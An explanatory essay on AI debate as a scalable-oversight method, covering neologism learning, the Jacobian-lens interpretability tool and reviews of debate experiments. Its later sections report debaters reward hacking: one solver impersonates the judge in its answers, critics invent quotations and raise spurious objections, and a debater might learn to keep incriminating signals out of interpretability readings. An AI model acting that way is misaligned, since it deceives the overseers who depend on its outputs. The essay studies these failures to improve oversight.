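A language model stores each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a new word to a model and train only that word's numbers. They take a question such as "How do I get promoted?", add "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap, and pair it with an answer that shows the intended quality. Training adjusts the word's numbers until the model tends to give answers of that kind when the word is in the prompt.

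They trained words for seven simple qualities, including flattery, brevity and wrongness, on 2,100 examples each. Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the examples for one word averaged 1.2. Using that word closed 98% of the gap, and the average across all seven words was 92%.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what its new words meant. Although the training examples contained no definitions, the model described "wrong" answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The model might have made this up, so they tested its descriptions by substituting them for the words in requests. An accurate description should change the answers in the same way as the word it replaces.

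Longer descriptions, which a stronger model summarised from Gemma's replies to a list of questions, closed 83% of the gap on average. The first synonym Gemma gave closed only 25%. Results also varied widely by concept. The word for heavy use of "like" closed the whole gap, while its description closed 32%. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even this description came partly from the stronger model, which may have detected how often Gemma was writing "like".

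A description can pass this test without helping a person. When Gemma was asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, it offered "lack". Few people would know what a "lack answer" is, but asking Gemma for one cut its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that a model asked about its new word sometimes answered with other words it had made up.

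For a debate, the test would have to use people, who would read the description and then try to pick out new examples, as the grandmasters did with puzzles. Hewitt and colleagues mostly used qualities that people already understood, which let them check the results but left open whether the method works for concepts that people lack. Their hardest case was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. No person could easily say what such answers have in common. The word succeeded about two thirds of the time, compared with 28% when they gave Gemma a few examples instead.

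In these experiments the model could read a new word but couldn't write it, so a debater couldn't have used it in an argument. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a second list of numbers that lets the model write the word too, and trains both lists on several forms of question instead of one kind of request.

### Which thoughts a model can put into words

A model may never be able to report some of what happens inside it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to people, who can describe a picture that comes to mind but not the brain activity that controls their breathing.

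Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool for finding the part that a model can report. They study several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The idea is to nudge the activations at one layer and see which words become more likely, either next or later in the text. One nudge in one text would reveal little, because the effect might depend on what that text was about. They therefore average over 1,000 texts:

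$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues' tool, the Jacobian lens, multiplies activations by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual step for turning activations into words. The result is a ranked list of words that those activations dispose the model to produce.

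Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden intermediate step, these swaps gave the expected new answer 70% of the time in two of the models and 54% in a smaller one. So the lens can pick out ideas the model is using, not just words it is about to output.

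About 25 of these word directions are active at a time, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part the J-space. They split the model's representations of concepts into the parts inside and outside the J-space, and changed each part separately to represent a new concept. Changing the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely reports in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part, even though the outside part was much larger.

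Much of what lies outside is grammar and bookkeeping, and some of it can move inside when a question calls for it, so it would be a mistake to conclude that models can't express nine tenths of what they know. For example, Claude can continue a passage and break the lines at about the right width without any number appearing in the lens. If someone asks how long the lines are, numbers appear and Claude answers correctly.

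Other results do resemble the knowledge the objection describes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. The processing that kept the text in Spanish did not depend on the model's ability to say "Spanish". When the researchers suppressed the J-space more broadly, Claude could still classify texts by sentiment but did much worse on questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

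A network that recognises cancerous moles might work in a similar way. When asked for its verdict, it could bring the word "cancerous" into the J-space while the processing behind the verdict stayed outside. A debater could then honestly report the conclusion without being able to give reasons for it.

The lens can't measure how much knowledge is impossible to state, because it is built from the model's existing vocabulary. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that match a single vocabulary entry, usually a word or part of a word. A concept that has no word would show up as several related words or not at all. Such a concept might be beyond human understanding, or it might just need a name. Training a new word that the model can also write would give that word its own direction in the lens, but no one in either line of work has tried combining the two methods.

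### Letting debaters look inside

Irving and colleagues expected debate to need other safety methods alongside it, and left how to combine them for future work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one combination. Alice and Bob debate as usual, but each can also question earlier versions of the other and examine their internals with interpretability tools. If Alice finds signs that Bob is planning to deceive the judge, she can present them and win.

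This proposal is mainly meant to catch dangerous debaters, but the same tools might help reveal knowledge that a debater can't argue for. Bob's unsupported claim that someone had hacked the vault's camera wasn't evidence, but a reading from inside the network wouldn't depend on what he chose to say. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens when Claude was in a test scenario, even when it hadn't mentioned being suspicious. If "fake" appeared while the predictor processed the vault's video, the judge would have a reason to reject the plan.

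No published study appears to have tested this proposal, or any other debate in which the debaters or the judge could examine a model's internals. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the debaters had a much simpler kind of private evidence, a text that they could quote from but the judge couldn't see. *Latent Debate* (2025) explains a single model's decision by treating signals inside the model as arguments for and against a claim, but it has no opposing debaters or judge.

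Someone other than the debaters would have to operate the lens, since a debater could choose the layer or moment that suited its case. If the readings affected who won, training might also gradually teach the network to keep incriminating words out of them.

### A debate about a new concept

None of these works describes a debate in which one side teaches the judge a new concept, so the following design is hypothetical. It uses the earlier disagreement about a mole.

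1. Alice says that the mole is cancerous because it has a pattern she calls "zel". She shows the judge 20 photographs of moles with the pattern and 20 without it.
2. Bob challenges the word. He can show photographs that it doesn't clearly cover, or argue that a simpler feature explains Alice's examples.
3. The organisers pick 20 new photographs, half of them of cancerous moles, that neither debater has seen. The judge and Alice separately decide which ones are zel.
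4. The organisers compare the judge's answers with Alice's, to find out whether the judge has learned the word. They also compare them with the biopsies, to find out whether the word predicts cancer.
5. If the word passes both tests, the judge decides whether the disputed mole is zel.

Alice and Bob share one track record, but "zel" has its own. If Bob invented a meaningless word for harmless moles, the judge would do no better with it than by guessing, which gets at least 15 of 20 right only about 2% of the time. The rules would have to limit the number of attempts, because a debater who could try 50 meaningless words would have about a 65% chance of at least one passing.

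Bob's objections matter even if the word passes. Suppose doctors tend to place a ruler beside moles that worry them, and Alice's examples of zel are really photographs with rulers. New photographs from the same clinics would contain rulers too, so the word would predict cancer quite well. Bob could show the judge harmless moles with rulers and cancerous ones without. The judge should use these cases to work out what the word means but not to score it, since Bob would pick them to support his side.

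With access to the network's internals, an operator could find out whether zel is Alice's real reason or something she made up for the judge. The operator could find the direction for zel, reduce it while the network examined the mole, and see whether the diagnosis changed. The swaps of "spider" and "ant" worked on the same principle. If the diagnosis stayed the same, zel might still predict cancer, but it would do little to explain the network's diagnosis.

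The judge has to learn a lot under this design. A grandmaster needed several puzzles and considerable study to learn part of one chess concept, and a diagnosis might depend on hundreds of faint patterns that each need a word. This raises, on a smaller scale, the earlier worry that explaining what a network knows may take more resources than training it.

Like imitative generalisation, the design also needs new cases with known answers. A judge can test "zel" against biopsies. In the vault example, Bob might coin a word for instructions that corrupt the camera's memory, but the judge could test it only if people had another way to tell when the memory was corrupt.

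## What debate experiments have and have not tested

A debate experiment needs a judge who is at a disadvantage to the debaters. Researchers can hide information from the judge, choose a judge who reasons less well, or pick a subject for which the judge lacks the concepts. The objection is mainly about missing concepts. But in 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge couldn't see. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", and most experiments over the next six years also hid information from the judge.

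### Hiding a picture

Irving and colleagues' own experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole picture, and one named the correct digit while the other named a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels until the judge, a small neural network, had seen four or six. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. Players couldn't fake a pixel, but they chose which ones to show by searching through possible games against that judge.

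Given six random pixels and no debate, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With debate, the honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though it had to beat all nine possible lies. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the dishonest player didn't have to name its digit at the start, the honest player won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games, because the dishonest player could change its claim to fit the pixels already revealed.

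A liar could easily beat the honest player by passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because players could reveal only pixels with ink on them. To refute an 8, the honest player needed to point to the gap where an 8 would have a stroke. It knew about the gap, and the judge could have used that fact, but the rules gave the player no way to convey it.

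Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game about a photograph of a cat or a dog, in which each debater could reveal one pixel. In their example, Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim that the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Her reply works because the judge already knows what grass looks like. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they played it only informally.

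### Hiding a story

Later studies used stories instead of pictures. Their questions came from QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, and the judge chose between one right answer and one wrong one.

Early experiments found no benefit from debate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debates in which hired writers argued for each answer and rebutted each other's arguments. Judges had up to five minutes for each decision and could look through the story. They were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only extracts the writers had picked, 72.8% when they also saw the arguments, and 72.2% when they saw the rebuttals too. The differences were not statistically significant. An earlier experiment with a single round of arguments had also found no benefit.

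In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely from the judge. Most of their debaters were members of New York University's debating team. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software confirmed were genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge with one adviser.

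*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. For each turn, a debater wrote 16 arguments, and another model picked the one it rated most persuasive. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer in the 2023 and 2024 studies.

| Year | Debaters or adviser | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
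|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The 2023 study had no unaided condition, but judges estimated each answer's chance of being right before the debate began. In 91% of debates, both estimates were between 45% and 55%, so the judges were close to guessing.

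Debate helped partly because an opponent could produce evidence that a dishonest adviser would leave out. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts under consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of the adviser. A judge in a debate didn't have to know what to ask for. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. When judges of human debates reached the wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of cases, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%.

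In 2023, judges were no more accurate with GPT-4 debates than with a single GPT-4 adviser, but GPT-4 was bad at deception and often repeated quotations. The stronger models that Khan and colleagues tested in 2024 did much better. In that study, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers became more persuasive.

These results support the original hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, but only for evidence that a debater can show the judge. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest debater without the quotation tool could invent a different story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that in one of Khan and colleagues' tests, quotations alone helped the judge more than quotations with arguments. The debaters may therefore have helped mainly by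 finding the right passages.

Parrish and colleagues may have found no benefit from debate partly because their judges could look at the story themselves. Their judges also couldn't question the debaters, but that probably mattered less, because in Khan and colleagues' study, human judges who could intervene during a debate were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript.

Both the 2023 and the 2024 study used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. This was a sensible way to make sure the answers were right, but it also meant that the judge would have understood the hidden material if shown it. The experiments therefore could not have included knowledge that those readers failed to grasp.

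Khan and colleagues recognise this limit, noting that stronger models may have "parametric knowledge", which is stored in the network's parameters and which no tool can easily quote or verify. What the network learned from ten million moles would be knowledge of this kind.

### When the judge sees everything and reasons less well

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge and the debaters saw the same material, and the judge was often a weaker model. Those six included school mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine.

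Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. On tasks where the article was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest judge were also more accurate with debate than with no help. But judges were more accurate still when they read the article themselves.

Debate hardly helped when nothing was hidden from the judge. On the text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters. These models are now old, but the contrast between the tasks suggests that much of the earlier benefit came from finding hidden evidence.

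The experiment also showed that a debater can state the decisive point and still lose. Kenton and colleagues read 12 failed debates on a logic task in which the judge had to apply stated rules to facts such as "Fae is a cat". The judge's own logical mistakes caused 11 of the failures. The losing debater had often identified the flaw, but the judge didn't act on it. The judge could understand every concept in these puzzles, so these were failures of reasoning, but nobody could distinguish them from failures to understand by looking only at the verdicts.

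Debate had a clearer advantage when the AI could choose its own answer, as it would in practice. A judge who heard only that AI tended to accept its answer whether or not it was right. When an opponent also argued, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong answer, though somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

More recent work has begun to explain why the results vary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. One model proposed an answer, and a critic that could agree or disagree commented on it. The judge saw the whole task. The score averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

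| Task | Proposer and critic (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

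Debate still helped when the gap in ability was largest. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it benefited as much as almost any other judge. Finding the rule for a grid puzzle is hard, but if a critic states a rule and points to a grid where the proposed answer breaks it, the judge can check that grid. A judge may therefore be able to use an idea it could not have come up with. This is a good result for debate, although the judge already had the concepts of colour, shape and symmetry, from which people usually build such rules.

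Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held for the two pairs that showed little or no gain. Under consultancy, gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. This fell to 16–31% once it could read a critic's opinion, which it tended to summarise instead of testing.

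This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs of models. The gain for the largest Qwen pair also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions, falling to 7.3 points when the researchers used simpler ones.

Further rounds made almost no difference. For the pairs that benefited, verdicts based on the opening statements alone matched those from the full debates in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant gain from extra rounds. The complexity results depend on an opponent who can follow an argument through many levels, but in these experiments most of the benefit came from a single criticism. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the deeper exchanges that a difficult concept might need.

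The same paper reviews a 2025 study by Engels, Baek and colleagues that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in skill, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Training debaters on a weaker judge's verdicts

A judge who picks the right side in a prepared debate might still give bad training signals, because debaters in training can discover the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy of a model, called Alice, wrote a solution, and another copy, called Bob, wrote a short critique. A weaker model read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and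 Bob earned 0.25. The researchers compared this with training in which Alice had no opponent.

Without Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while her reward kept rising. She had learned to add remarks posing as the judge or Bob. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such remarks. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. When the researchers instead rewarded her for matching the true answers, she reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

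The improvement of two percentage points is small. The stability is more valuable, because developers who don't have the answers couldn't tell when to stop training. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned during debate training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, apparently because that was an easier way to win. But she also learned to ignore it when she trained without Bob, so the change can't be attributed to debate alone.

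Another experiment in the study comes closer to testing the objection. The researchers gave Bob a fixed set of Alice's solutions and used the true answers to train him in two ways. When they rewarded him for classifying the solutions himself, he learned to do it accurately. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob could learn to tell which solutions were right, but much of that ability didn't improve the judge's verdicts.

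The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes too noisy. They have no evidence that it lacked a concept, and this is unlikely given that the subject was mathematics. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the paper acknowledges that the judge and the debaters had similar designs and training data, so they had probably learned much the same mathematical ideas.

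Bob's critiques were also limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, they grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The limits prevented this, but the researchers note that they also keep a critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth. If a weaker judge needed 400 words to understand a mistake, Bob would lose reward for explaining it properly, so knowing about that mistake would be less useful to him than finding a simpler complaint.

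A much weaker judge relied more on the debate. The researchers stopped this judge from reasoning before it voted and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Adding a rebuttal from Alice then helped, raising her accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But the debates were not very honest. Without a rebuttal, Bob mostly bluffed and often invented quotations from Alice's solution. The better verdicts don't show that the debaters explained themselves well.

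The paper also describes two less encouraging studies from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and found that the answers improved, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the best. Their critics also improved accuracy, but optimising the critic against its opponent added little.

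### How close anyone has come to missing concepts

A judge that gets a graduate-level chemistry question wrong may lack a concept, or it may know all the concepts and make a slip. Kenton and colleagues' science questions could have led to both kinds of error. They also turned the same question set into a hidden-article task, using an expert's explanation of the correct answer as the article. Letting the judge read the explanation would not reliably show which kind of error it had made, because the explanation reveals the answer and the judge could pick it without following the reasoning.

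The 2020 physics debates came closer to testing whether debate can surface knowledge a judge cannot understand, but a layperson could have learned the unfamiliar concepts from an ordinary physics book. The AlphaZero study used concepts that were probably new even to grandmasters, but it had no opposing debaters.

In the game Deception Chess, a weak player chooses moves with help from stronger players, some of whom are trying to mislead them. The game is a useful model of debate because the advisers understand the position better than the weak player, who acts as the judge, even though everyone can see the whole board. An adviser might recommend giving up a pawn because doing so leaves Black with a "bad bishop", one blocked by Black's own pawns. A beginner may not know the term or be able to judge how much a bad bishop matters in this position.

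Chess teachers often explain bad bishops to beginners, so a weak player who loses when some advisers are dishonest may have needed a few lessons, more time, or better arguments from the honest side. The loss wouldn't show that the honest adviser's knowledge was beyond the player's understanding. A player could also win without understanding the advice, by working out from the advisers' behavior which one to trust.

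None of these experiments gives debaters knowledge that the judge demonstrably can't understand even with full access to it. Most never check whether the judge lacks a concept. Michael and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that debate can extract everything the debaters know. They suggest that the best arguments on some questions might be too complex for the judge, so the debate would end in a stalemate. They hope the judge would then remain uncertain, but in their experiment, judges who were at least 90% confident tended to be overconfident.

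### A test that could settle more of the question

A decisive experiment would need questions with known answers that depend on a concept the debaters have and the judge lacks. Chess endgames could provide them. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the wins take hundreds of moves. Two copies of a strong chess network could debate whether White can force a win from one of these positions. Each could show at most ten moves, so that they couldn't settle the question by playing the game out.

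The experiment might run as follows.

1. Researchers look for a pattern inside the network that separates won positions from drawn ones and that chess players don't appear to use. They suppress the pattern to check that the network then makes more mistakes.
2. They give a group of players unlimited time, chess books and the best written explanation that anyone can produce. If the players still do no better than chance on positions that turn on the pattern, they lack the concept and can't get it by reading.
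3. They randomly assign new players of similar strength to judge alone, with one adviser, or after a debate. Another group first studies examples with the correct results and then judges alone.
4. Afterwards, every player tries new positions that turn on the same pattern, without help.
5. The researchers repeat the experiment with positions that turn on a familiar idea, such as a bad bishop.

The adviser should be wrong in half of the cases, as in the earlier studies. Another group could have an adviser that chooses its own answer. This is more realistic, but the researchers would need to look separately at the cases it gets wrong, because if the adviser is right 95% of the time, a player can score 95% by always believing it.

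Debate can fail for ordinary reasons, such as poor debaters or inattentive judges, so the experiment needs familiar positions for comparison. If debate raised judges' accuracy from 50% to 75% on familiar positions but left it at 50% on unfamiliar ones, the missing concept would be the likely cause of the failure. If players who studied examples then reached 70% on the unfamiliar positions, debate would also have failed to convey something people could learn.

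The result would favour debate if players reached 70% on the unfamiliar positions after a debate but were still guessing when they tried new ones alone. The debate would then have given them good grounds for a verdict without teaching them the concept, as supporters of debate hope it can. If they also did well on the new positions, the debate would have taught them the concept. The worst result would be an accuracy well below 50% after debate, because training on those verdicts would reward the wrong answers.

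If the players who studied examples also failed, the experiment couldn't show whether they were unable to learn the concept or had been taught it poorly. The researchers could provide more examples or try better players, but even repeated failures wouldn't prove that a person could never learn the concept.

The test would need about 390 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% accuracy. The AlphaZero study was far smaller.

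Language models would be cheaper judges than chess players. Researchers could remove every trace of an idea from a small model's training text, confirm that the trained model couldn't use the idea, and then have it judge thousands of debates between debaters who could use it. They could also train the debaters on the verdicts, which would be impractical with chess players as judges. But researchers can only remove an idea they can already recognise, and an idea that people have words for may be much easier to argue about than one that exists only inside a network.
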